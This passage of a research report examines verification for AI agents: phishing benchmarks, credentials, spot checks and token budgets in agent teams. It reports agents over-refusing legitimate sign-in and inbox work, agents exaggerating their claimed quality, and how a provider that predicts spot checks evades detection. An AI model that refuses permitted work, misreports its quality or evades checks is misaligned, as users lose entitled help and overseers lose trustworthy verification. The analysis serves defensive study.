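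A domain comparison misses plain HTTP on the correct domain, which accounts for 12.5% of the phishing cases. With verification, Opus leaked in 12.0% of cases and Sonnet in 12.5%, as would happen if they caught almost everything except plain HTTP. Across all directed conditions, Opus leaked in 90.6% of the plain HTTP cases but only 9.4% of those with a misspelled domain. Ahmed and colleagues confirm that plain HTTP can pass even an explicit domain check.

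A perfect domain comparison would catch only six of the eight cues. If half of all sites are phishing, as in the benchmark, a matching domain lowers the probability of phishing from 50% to 20%. An agent that treats a match as proof that a site is legitimate makes a mistake similar to the orchestrator's in TrustFork. For websites, however, the missing evidence is easy to add, because an ordinary program can require encryption and a valid certificate.

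The benchmark also favors exact matching because each fictional service has only one official domain. Real companies often send customers to a separate domain to sign in or pay, so a rule that accepts only the official domain would probably reject more legitimate pages on the real web.

### More evidence or more caution

In the directed setting, users either made a neutral request or asked the agent to check the link before signing in. Asking for the check lowered GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 59.9% to 9.4% but raised its false refusal rate from 0% to 46.9%. The request doesn't tell the model the official address, and on average across conditions with and without that address, it mostly made the model less willing to act.

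The autonomous setting also tested a vault policy, which instructed the agent to enter account information only on the service's official domain and to reach the account through that domain when acting on a request in a message. The agent again received the official domains. The policy had no enforcement like that of the blocking systems for customer service, so each model had to interpret it.

| Model, sorting an inbox | Measure | No guidance | Domain verification | Vault policy |
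|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Leaked | 16.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| | Refused | 31.2% | 28.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Leaked | 43.8% | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| | Refused | 87.5% | 31.2% | 40.6% |

For Gemini, the vault policy reduced leaks by 10.5 points and completion by 56.3 points. Domain verification gave it the same addresses and slightly improved both measures, so the drop in completion must come from how Gemini responded to the policy's wording. With the same policy, GPT-5.6-Luna did much better on both measures than without guidance. The effects of the safety instructions in the chemistry laboratory also varied widely between models.

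By the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, Gemini's extra caution is justified only if the harm from a leak is more than about 5.4 times the value of a completed task. This assumes that half of the requests are phishing and ignores recovery and compute. If one request in 100 is phishing, the figure rises to about 530. A stolen bank password may well do that much harm, but a stolen shopping password may not.

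The scoring probably overstates the loss, however. The user asked the agent to sort the inbox, not to sign in. An agent that reports a genuine account notice and leaves the decision to the user may be doing what the user wants, but the benchmark counts this as a false refusal. The directed results are easier to interpret because the user explicitly asked the agent to sign in.

Even the successful form of verification would produce many false alarms where phishing is rare, so what happens after a refusal still matters. If one request in 100 were phishing, GPT-5-mini's rates with guidance imply that about two thirds of its refusals would be false, down from 99% without guidance. This estimate depends heavily on the 1.6% false-refusal rate, which comes from only three refusals in 192 runs.

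### Finding the real site after rejecting a false one

A phishing message can refer to a real need, such as an unpaid bill. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents could ignore the false link and sign in at the real site. The agent could find the real address in its account records or work it out from an earlier genuine email. A run counted as a recovery only if the correct password reached the real site and the phishing site received nothing.

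GPT-5-mini recovered most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases. It leaked in 10.4% and left the rest unfinished. It recovered in about 31% of the cases without a leak, which roughly corresponds to the recovery rate *r*. The other models recovered in 13.5% of cases or fewer. Opus 4.8 never leaked or recovered, but it escalated 722 cases in a slightly larger set of 768, which may be a good outcome if the user is available.

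GPT-5-mini recovered more often when its account records contained the full sign-in link (38.1% of cases) than when it had to find the domain in an old email (17.3%). The vault policy that made Gemini refuse most legitimate inbox requests also raised Gemini's recovery rate from 2.2% to 34.4%, perhaps because it instructs the agent to go to the known domain itself, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate. Urgency had a larger effect on GPT-5-mini, which recovered in 54.2% of cases when the user pressed for quick action and in none when the user asked for caution, although some cautious users had in effect asked it to stop.

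### Checking the property that matters

An identity check is useful when the danger depends on who the other party is and the verifier has a trusted reference for comparison. Both conditions hold when entering a password on a website, because the danger is sending it to the wrong site and the official domain is the reference. A model's name does not show whether a particular copy has received a harmful instruction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly uses an identity credential for who is acting and with what authority, and a separate profile for how reliable the agent is.

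An orchestrator could ask agents for proof of reliability instead of proof of brand. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest claimed score gave an average quality of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random. Choosing by attested scores gave 0.95. But the simulation set the attested scores equal to the agents' true quality, so this result shows the benefit of perfect attestation, not whether anyone can provide it. Choosing by claimed scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mainly those with many dishonest agents and large exaggerations.

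Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with three versions of Claude. The version with the highest claimed quality had been instructed to answer in only a sentence or two. Choosing by claimed quality gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10. Choosing by attestation and choosing at random both gave 9.30, so attestation avoided the version with the exaggerated claim but did no better than chance. His earlier *LDP* (2026) similarly found that accurate information about where answers came from didn't significantly improve the combined result, while unreliable information made it worse.

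Identity can also be useful without influencing whom the orchestrator trusts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends traceable identities so that people can determine which agent did what, for whom and with what authorization. It also recommends credentials limited in scope and duration, and a new attestation when the underlying model changes. A harness could use such credentials to restrict what each subagent may do while showing the orchestrator only neutral labels. Mao and colleagues tested hiding identities separately from attesting them, so their results don't show whether combining the two would keep the benefits of both.

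## The computing cost of proving identity and honest execution

In the test by Mao and colleagues, attestation meant comparing each subagent's model with a trusted list, which takes almost no computation. That works inside one company. When agents belong to different companies, neither side controls the other's records, so each needs evidence it can check itself. An agent can prove its identity in as little as a few milliseconds, but proving that a remote agent ran the model it promised takes much more computation. A verifier may therefore be able to check only a sample of the work.

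### Exchanging a signed credential

Suppose the passenger's assistant, run by a travel company, asks the airline's agent to change a flight. The exchange relies on pairs of keys. An agent signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The travel company issues a credential, a signed statement that contains the assistant's public key, its permissions and their expiry time. The assistant sends the credential with its request. Because anyone could have copied the credential, the assistant also signs something new, such as a random number that the airline has just chosen. The airline's harness then verifies both signatures, the expiry time and whether the permissions cover a flight change. Last, it checks whether the travel company has revoked the credential, or cancelled it early. If the assistant needs proof that it has reached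 the real airline, the two sides repeat the exchange with their roles reversed.

Checking revocation is the step most likely to need a network request. *BlockA2A* (2025) proposes storing each agent's revocation status on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's identity document. The receiver looks up both, fetches the document from separate storage and checks that it matches the hash. *BlockA2A* also suggests keeping local copies of documents and access tokens to save time. A local copy of the revocation status would be less useful because it could miss a recent revocation.

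*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that mostly avoids the lookup by letting credentials expire in under an hour. Before a credential expires, an attacker who captures it may be able to reuse it. A one-hour credential captured at a random moment has half an hour left on average.

In this protocol, an agent that passes work on adds a signed block to the credential, and the block can only narrow the permissions. For example, a user's system might let an orchestrator search and send email with a budget of $5, and the orchestrator might let a subagent only search, with a budget of $1. But the budget is only a ceiling written into each credential. The verifier doesn't add up what agents spend, so the orchestrator could give ten subagents $1 each, and the harness would have to stop them from spending $10 in total.

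### Measured and simulated delays

Prakash measured the delay with working software on one computer. Credentials raised the time for a simple tool call from 0.30 to 0.52 milliseconds. In a task with two live calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, passing on and verifying credentials took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.09%. He ran that task only ten times, but the model calls took over a thousand times as long as the credentials, so more runs would hardly change the conclusion. Using one computer is a bigger limitation, because agents at different companies may first have to fetch each other's public keys over the internet, and this test can't measure how long that takes.

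The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks in the study. These were six fixed violations, such as using an expired credential, each repeated 100 times, so they are closer to six results than 600. An agent that misuses permissions it holds would pass every check.

Blockchain lookups make requests slower. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) compared 455 requests that included a lookup to 459 that didn't. With the lookup, the average total time rose from 53 to 78 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile rose from 165 to 243 milliseconds. The overhead grew with the number of delegations, from about 12.5% for one to over 60% for three. Even so, the average request with a lookup took far less time than a typical model call.

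*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) reports a much longer delay for producing a zero-knowledge proof, with a median of 2.79 seconds. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data it used. In this case, an agent proves that its next action complies with a policy.

The 2.79-second figure comes from a simulation of up to 1,000 agents, not a running system. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building the real cryptographic software, so they drew delays from a statistical distribution and used published benchmarks to set its median to about 2.79 seconds. The simulated median therefore reproduces their input. They also report that changing the delays by 20% in either direction moved the median only to 2.71 or 2.88 seconds, although a 20% change in every delay would have moved it by over half a second. The result that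 none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded depends on the assumption that attackers never adapt.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that the payments company Block uses short-lived credentials for its software in production, but gives no figures for the delay this adds. *InterSAGE* (2026), the successor to *BlockA2A* from the same developers, replaces the blockchain with general-purpose cryptography so that it can also run on small devices and on networks with no outside connection.

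### How often to check identity

If every agent in a system deals directly with every other, *n* agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the number of identity checks could grow in the same way, and say the field has no baseline measurements of the overhead for large fleets of agents.

The growth matters less when each check is fast. With 1,000 agents, each agent would need about 1.5 seconds to verify its 999 partners once, at the 1.46 milliseconds per verification in Prakash's test with Gemini. Many systems also have far fewer connections. An orchestrator with 999 subagents that never contact each other has only 999 pairs to check.

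How often checks are run can affect computing cost more than the number of agents does. Suppose 100 agents are fully connected, and each pair has one session of 50 messages, one of which requests a high-risk action. The table shows the time the agents would spend on checks in total. It assumes 1.46 milliseconds for a signature check, 49.7 milliseconds for a check with a blockchain lookup and 2.79 seconds for producing a zero-knowledge proof. These figures come from different set-ups, and one is simulated, so only large differences are meaningful.

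| When agents check | Number of checks | Signatures | Blockchain lookup | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every message | 247,500 | 6 minutes | 3.4 hours | 8 days |
| Once per session, both ways | 9,900 | 14 seconds | 8 minutes | 7.7 hours |
| Every high-risk action | 4,950 | 7 seconds | 4 minutes | 3.8 hours |

If agents check only at the start of a session, an agent whose credential is revoked halfway through can keep acting. Checking only high-risk actions requires the harness to identify them, and several low-risk actions may together do serious harm.

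A system can also combine a compute-intensive check at the start of a session with a lightweight signature on every message. Otsuka and colleagues describe two existing standards that help with this. One ties an access token to a private key and requires a new signature for each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Under the other, the receiver gets an alert when an issuer withdraws access, so it doesn't have to keep checking whether access is still valid.

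### Proving that a client is an agent

A valid credential doesn't show that its holder uses a language model. A company could give its credential to an ordinary script that floods a service with junk requests. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose that web services ask for evidence that a language model participated, meaning that its output helped to interpret information, choose an action or write a response. This reverses the familiar test in which users prove they are human. It is meant to make abuse require more computation, because a model uses computation for every answer and a script uses almost none.

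The service fills a template with randomly chosen facts to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and a question about it. The service can compute the answer directly because it chose the facts, while the client has to work it out from the text.

Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with scores ranging from 85% to 100%. Each answer used 1,647 tokens on average, and the median response time ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, depending on the model. The service took about 0.33 milliseconds to create a challenge and check the answer, so the client does nearly all of the computing. One challenge would add about 2% to token use on the airline tasks, where GLM-4-9B used a median of 81,000 tokens, and about 80% on a quick lookup that needs 2,000.

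A script that only searched for nearby matching words passed 21% of the challenges. If a service allowed five attempts with new questions, and the results were independent, this script would get in 69% of the time. Requiring two correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to about 4%, but would double the number of tokens used and reject about 7% of agents with average accuracy. For the weakest model in the test, the rejection rate would be 28%.

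A client can also use a model to pass one challenge and then let a script do the rest. The challenge then uses an average of less than two tokens per request over 1,000 requests. Xu and Li point out that frequent challenges burden honest agents, while broad permissions let a script do more after each challenge.

They also tried to recognize agents from their behaviour on a shopping website, which requires no extra tokens from the agent. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks that were not in their training data. However, the test used the same three agent programs as the training data, so accuracy could be lower for agents that behave differently. A script that imitates an agent's behaviour well enough could also pass without using a model.

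### Proving which model ran

A company that charges for a large language model can save money by answering with a smaller one than it promised. Customers can judge the answers, but they can't tell from a good answer which model wrote it. At least three methods give better evidence: repeating the computation, requiring a mathematical proof that it was done correctly, or running it on hardware that can attest to the software it runs.

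Recomputation is the simplest way to verify honest execution. A validator runs the same model on the same input and compares the results. Checking everything this way roughly doubles the computation. The validator also needs its own copy of the model, so outsiders can't use this method when the developer keeps the weights private.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company running the model does the extra work. It expresses the model's calculations as a system of equations and produces a proof that they hold. Checking the proof is much easier for the customer than producing it is for the company, and the company can keep its model secret. But a language model performs billions or trillions of operations per response, and some are hard to express as equations. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, call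 these proofs computationally infeasible with current methods. That may be too strong, since they cite a 2024 paper on zkLLM, a system designed to produce them, but the overhead is a serious obstacle. The 2.79 seconds in the Aegis simulation was the time to prove that an action met a policy, a much smaller computation than running a language model.

Secure hardware avoids the second run and the equations. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, encrypts its memory and signs a statement identifying the code it loaded. One statement can cover many responses, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody has yet measured at scale how much energy this kind of cryptographic checking uses.

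Like signatures, these methods do not show that an answer is correct. Otsuka and colleagues note that secure hardware will faithfully run an agent that a prompt injection has compromised.

### Recomputing a small part of the output

Chong and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed to check a response by recomputing only part of it. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model, settings, random seed, hardware and software are the same, the text should be the same every time. A validator can therefore take the prompt and the first part of the response as input, generate the next few tokens and compare them with the original.

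In a test with the open model Llama 3, generating a 792-token response took 32.13 seconds. Verifying it by regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about one twelfth of the time, and regenerating the last 400 took 19.85 seconds. Verification was somewhat slower per token than the original generation, so it saves time only by checking part of the response.

Checking only the last 50 tokens would miss changes elsewhere, so several validators each choose segments at random. In the paper's example, an agent has altered 2 of 20 segments. Ten validators detect the change 65% of the time if each checks one segment, and 88% if each checks two. A simulation with 10,000 trials per setting matched these figures, but it tested only the arithmetic of random sampling and did not use a language model.

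Ten validators that each check two independently chosen segments regenerate 20 segments in total, as many as the whole response contains. They still miss the change 12% of the time because some of them choose the same segments. If they divided the 20 segments among themselves, they would catch every alteration with the same computation. Independent choices are useful mainly when validators can't rely on each other to check their share.

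The method also needs identical hardware and software. When Chong and colleagues generated a response on one model of Nvidia graphics processor and checked it on another, verification failed even though the response was honest. Different processors round numbers slightly differently. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the text after it may differ. The false-rejection rate could be close to 100% for an honest agent whose processor differs from the verifier's.

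Chong and colleagues assume that honest outputs always agree on matching hardware, but don't report how often they do. Allowing for small differences would reduce false rejections but make cheating harder to detect. The researchers leave such approximate matching to future work.

### The arithmetic of random spot checks

The same idea works across many responses. Suppose an agent falsifies a share *q* of its outputs, for example by using a smaller model. An output chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − q. If a verifier chooses *k* outputs independently, they are all genuine with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false output is therefore

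1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If an agent falsifies *q* = 5% of its outputs, 59 checks give about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified output. For small *q*, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/*q* checks, so an agent that falsifies 1% of its outputs calls for 299. The total number of outputs hardly matters. At *q* = 5%, 59 checks are enough for 10,000 outputs or for a million.

Spot checks are therefore suited to catching a company that cheats often to save money, but they protect poorly against an agent that behaves honestly until it can steal one valuable password. If one output in a million is false, 59 checks will almost certainly miss it.

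The formula assumes that a check never makes a mistake. If it detects only 80% of the false outputs it examines, *q* becomes 0.8*q*, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 74. False rejections do more damage, because if a check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine outputs, an honest agent will fail at least one of 59 checks 45% of the time. A verifier with that error rate would need to repeat failed checks or act only after several failures. Rounding differences between processors can cause false rejections, so they are a serious problem for spot checks too.

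A cheat that can predict every check is never caught, however many checks there are, because it can run the promised model on the outputs the verifier will examine and falsify the rest. If it can predict only half of the 59 checks, the other half still catch it about 78% of the time.

The verifier can prevent this by waiting until the agent has committed to its outputs before choosing at random what to check. The agent commits by sending either the outputs or a hash of them, so the verifier can detect any later change. Special test questions are weaker because an agent may recognize them. The challenges in *Proof-of-Agentness* have this problem, since the client can always recognize them as tests.

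### Stronger checks for riskier actions

The computing needed for proof and the harm from a mistake vary widely between actions, so several proposals match the check to the action. Otsuka and colleagues suggest requiring strong credentials only at high-risk decision points. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that an irreversible task, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, needs stricter controls than a reversible one, such as drafting an email. They also point out that the overhead of monitoring may make a human the less expensive choice for some critical tasks. Matching the check to the action is consistent with the earlier rule that greater potential harm justifies a check that uses more computing.

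Tiered verification gives attackers a reason to stay below the threshold. If an airline thoroughly verifies only refunds above $100, an attacker can ask for ten refunds of $90. Requiring a minimum level of random checks on low-risk actions would make the attacker more likely to be caught.

Suppose the minimum is to check 1% of outputs at random. Each false output then has a 1% chance of detection, so an agent produces an average of 99 undetected false outputs before the verifier catches one. This average is the same however often the agent cheats, although an agent that cheats rarely goes longer before it is caught. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed about 100 times what the agent gains from each false output. For a company that saves a cent per response by using a smaller model, a penalty of a little over a dollar would be enough. For a stolen $90 refund, the penalty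 would have to be about $9,000, which an anonymous agent could refuse to pay.

### Incentives to skip checks

A company that skips checks saves their full cost but may bear only part of the harm. Suppose a check costs 2 cents per task and prevents an average of 5 cents of harm, of which 1 cent falls on the company and 4 cents on other people. The check is worth having overall, but the company saves an average of 1 cent per task by skipping it. If customers can't tell which companies check, it can also charge less than a competitor that does. A compulsory minimum level of checking removes this advantage, provided someone tests whether companies comply.

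Even checks that need very little computation are often missing. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that connect agents to tools. His protocol adds less than a quarter of a millisecond to a call, so computing time can't be the main reason checks are missing. A company also has to set up keys, replace them regularly, connect its systems to other companies' and deal with honest agents that the checks wrongly reject.

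Large companies can bear those fixed costs more easily. Otsuka and colleagues expect strict identity requirements to create two tiers of agents, in which access depends on an organization's resources instead of its trustworthiness. Large companies have staff and software to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small open-source projects often do not. Proof of honest execution could widen the gap, because it may require a particular processor or a second copy of the model. A small company with an honest agent might then be unable to afford the proof.

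Raising the compulsory minimum can also backfire. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks agents without approved credentials, some employees keep using them through unofficial channels, where nobody checks or records anything. They suggest simpler ways for small organizations to obtain credentials. A basic signature takes almost no computation, so a low compulsory minimum could cover nearly every agent if someone else paid for the set-up. Proving which model ran still takes more computation, so a minimum that required it could not yet cover as many agents.

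## Checked plans and handoffs under a fixed token budget

A company that can prove which model ran still has to decide how to split that model's tokens between the work and checking it. In the step model, a check added calls to the task and the error rate *e* stayed fixed. Under a fixed budget, the verifier and any retry leave fewer tokens for the agent's own work, so checking can raise *e*. Suppose a subagent has 1,500 tokens for a step. If the verifier takes 200 and the harness reserves 400 for a retry, 900 remain for the first attempt.

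A team of agents also spends tokens on handoffs, where one agent summarizes its results for the next. The next agent can use only what the summary contains.

### Tests written along with the plan

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, in which the orchestrator, called the planner, writes tests for each subtask as it divides up the work. Each test is either a short Python program or a written criterion for a language model to judge. The planner also names every input and output so that later subagents know what they will receive. A smaller model does each subtask without seeing the overall task, and the verifier rejects the result if any test fails.

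After a rejection, the subagent receives the error message or the verifier's explanation and tries again, for up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt fails, the planner reads the record of the failure, writes a new plan and starts the whole task again. It can write up to five plans.

In one competition problem, the task was to find a value of *x* that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another number, *a*. The subagent answered 2 and −2. The second answer was wrong, because the left side of the equation equals 0 for every *a* when *x* is −2, which makes −2 always a solution. When *x* is 2, the left side is always 16, so 2 is never a solution. A general verifier, given only the subtask's instruction to check against, accepted both answers. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python test that caught the mistake, and the subagent corrected it on the next attempt.

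The table gives accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o mini as subagent and verifier. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025.

| Dataset | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan, no check | Plan, general check | VeriMAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiHopRAG (news questions) | 61.2% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 81.1% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
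| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 27.0% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.0% | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 25.0% | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP scored highest on every dataset, but GPT-4.1 working alone came close on most of them. Only the 9.8-point gain over GPT-4.1 on MultiHopRAG is clearly too large to be chance. VeriMAP solved just three more of the 74 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard and two more of the 500 in Olympiads. Xu and colleagues also report a 9.8-point gain on Olympiads, but that compares VeriMAP using OpenAI's o3 as planner with o3 alone.

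When VeriMAP had only one plan, it scored 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 32.0% on Olympiads, below GPT-4.1 alone. The small lead it has on these datasets when it can replan therefore depends on the computation used for new plans, whereas GPT-4.1 alone got only one run.

Planning without checks often made results worse. On GSM8K, it cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 90.0% to 57.2%, and adding the general check raised accuracy to 87.0%. The check mostly offset the loss caused by splitting up problems that one small model could already solve.

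Some stronger models were also less accurate when they delegated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions correctly alone and 64.6% as VeriMAP's planner. On HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.6%, and o3's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that writing a good plan can be harder than solving the problem. Another likely cause is that GPT-4o mini still did the subtasks, so delegating moved the work to a weaker model.

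### How good the tests were, and their price

On BigCodeBench-Hard, the general verifier accepted wrong programs in 71.6% of tasks. Its team got the same share of tasks wrong, so the verifier caught none of the wrong programs. VeriMAP's tests accepted wrong programs in 23.0% of tasks but rejected correct ones in 21.6%. If these percentages are also shares of all tasks, the tests rejected more than half of the correct programs.

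Requiring every test to pass makes such false rejections more likely. VeriMAP ran about 17 tests per task on this dataset. If each test independently had a 1% chance of rejecting correct work, about 16% of correctly completed tasks would fail at least one test.

Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP cost about $0.001 more per task than a single agent. This difference understates the extra computation because they priced GPT-4.1's tokens at about 13 times the price of GPT-4o mini's. A design that fits a dollar budget may therefore exceed a token budget. The subagents cost the most, followed by the verifier and then the planner. For programming tasks, VeriMAP spent more on planning and less on verification, since running a Python test takes no model tokens.

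### Dividing one budget four ways

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the choice between one agent that keeps its whole history and a series of agents that each start from the previous one's summary. The attention tax is the extra loss the single agent incurs at a step because its history has grown. The handoff tax is the extra loss from starting with a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter text.

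The model measures loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of success, so losses from successive steps add up. A small loss is close to the probability of failure, so a handoff tax of 0.02 means each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. Splitting the task helps when the attention taxes it avoids exceed the handoff taxes it adds.

At each handoff, the same budget has to cover the summary, the next agent's attempt, the verifier and one possible retry. In the 1,500-token example, a 300-token summary leaves 600 tokens for the attempt if there is a check and 1,200 if there isn't.

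The verifier's detection rate also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it would normally catch 80% of errors, but in a quarter of cases the cause of the error misleads the verifier too. Its detection rate *d* is then 60%. Anchan and Sen assume that a check never spoils correct work, so a checked step fails with probability e(1 − dr), where *r* is the recovery rate. The check helps if

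e(1 − dr) < e₀

Here *e* is the agent's error rate with the smaller budget, and e₀ is its error rate when it can also use the tokens set aside for the verifier and the retry. With d = 0.6 and r = 0.9, the check helps if the smaller budget multiplies the error rate by less than about 2.2.

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. With their illustrative values, a fresh agent gets 1.04% of transactions wrong, while a single agent's error rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. The handoff tax is 0.02. Suppose cutting the attempt from 1,200 tokens to 600 raises the fresh agent's error rate to 1.5% or, in a worse case, to 3%. The table applies the model to a ledger of 30 transactions, with a handoff after each one unless stated otherwise.

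| Design | Failure per fresh step | Whole ledger correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent throughout | – | 32% |
| Fresh agents, no check | 1.04% | 41% |
| Check, error rate rises to 1.5% | 0.69% | 45% |
| Check, error rate rises to 3% | 1.38% | 37% |
| Check, error rate rises to 1.5%, 3% false rejections | 0.99% | 42% |
| Handoff every five transactions, no check | 1.0–1.8% | 59% |

The same verifier raises success in one case and lowers it in another, depending on how much the agent's performance drops when it has fewer tokens. The false rejections, which the original model leaves out, remove most of the gain even though the agent recovers from 90% of them.

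Handing over less often helps far more than any of these checks. Even if a verifier removed every error in the transactions, success would be only about 55%, because the verifier can't restore what 29 summaries left out. Anchan and Sen derive that the best number of steps between handoffs is roughly √(2h/a), where *h* is the handoff tax and *a* is the increase in loss with each further step. Here the formula gives 4.5 steps.

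They then tested the splitting without the checking, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Fresh agents took over every five transactions. The test used 100 ledgers of each length. With 20 transactions, the team reached the correct final balance in 64% of ledgers and a single agent in 49%. The rates were 18% and 4% with 50 transactions, and 10% and 0% with 100.

The model had predicted the winner at every length, although Anchan and Sen chose their analysis method only after the runs were complete. The experiment also didn't establish that handoffs do harm, since the interval for the handoff tax, −0.10 to 0.18, includes zero.

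The token budgets matched only partly. Each step had the same limit, but the team's summaries were extra, so the team generated twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers. On the longest ledgers, the team generated about as many tokens as the single agent but read only a tenth as many, because the single agent had to reread its whole history at every step.

### Paying for a team and paying for its checks

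*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured coordination across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. Centralized agents report to an orchestrator that reviews their work. Decentralized agents debate each other, and hybrid teams use both an orchestrator and debate. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent.

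| Arrangement | Overhead | Success, financial analysis | Success, Minecraft planning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 0% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | 58% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralized | 263% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralized | 285% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, the agents had separate questions to research at the same time. The Minecraft tasks required a few actions in order, such as finding a recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to inspect an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. On the other four benchmarks, the centralized team's success ranged from 19% below the single agent's to about the same.

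Independent agents neither communicate nor check each other, so their 58% overhead comes from running several agents. The centralized team's 285% overhead also covers assigning work, exchanging messages and reviewing results. The study doesn't break that figure down further, so it doesn't show how much of the overhead comes from checking.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralized ones, and attribute the difference to the orchestrator's review. These factors estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The orchestrator also divides the work and combines the results, so its review may not be the reason for the smaller factor.

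VeriMAP's comparison systems separate the two effects better, at least for accuracy. On HumanEval, moving from one small agent to a planned team lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding the general check raised it by 10.1. On MultiHopRAG, the same two steps raised accuracy by 5.8 and 10.6 points. But the team also had a stronger model as planner, adding the check also added retries, and no single agent had the same verifier. Fully separating the effects would require testing a single agent with that verifier at matched compute.

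In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the latest version of their study (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim and colleagues report that a single agent's success rate is the most reliable predictor of whether adding agents will help. Extra agents are unlikely to help once that rate passes a threshold, which the earlier version put at 45%. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation cases on two programming and command-line benchmarks, but each case used only 20 tasks, so a single task moved the success rate by five points. Kim and colleagues now describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

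### Nine studies compared on equal terms

A team can beat a single answer from one model just because it makes more attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies with 516 team configurations and sorted the comparisons by what the single model was allowed to use.

| What the single model could use | Average difference for the team |
|---|---:|
| One direct answer | −3.2 points |
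| Several sampled answers | −5.1 points |
| A matched limit on thinking tokens or iterations | −1.2 points |

Across the last two groups, the team trailed by an average of 4.2 points and did not score higher in 74% of comparisons. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one direct answer and the study also reported a result for several samples. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the result for several samples.

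Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also describes four kinds of case in which teams did better:

- In one study, teams led by an average of 2.0 points. It compared them with single agents at similar points on curves of accuracy against compute, without matching individual tasks.
- Teams led by 7.7 points when each chain of reasoning had only 100 tokens, but trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points with 500 or more.
- A team with tools that the single agent lacked scored 96.5%, compared with 57.0%.
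- Teams gained on tasks where agents could search for information in parallel, unlike planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

Anchan and Sen explain the 96.5% differently, attributing the gain to shorter texts. The task buried investors' transactions in long price tables, and the successful design assigned each investor to fresh agents. Because the design also introduced ordinary code to direct the agents, the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The design raised GPT-5's score by 39.5 points and GPT-4o's by only half a point, which suggests that splitting a task helps only if the model can do the pieces.

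The averages describe these nine studies, not multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, and only two compared systems under the same limit on tokens or iterations. In one of those two, the average changes from −0.7 to +0.2 points if we leave out a design in which a single agent refined its own work. The other is the study by Kim and colleagues, but PACE includes only its results on programming and command-line tasks, which leaves out its large gain in financial analysis.

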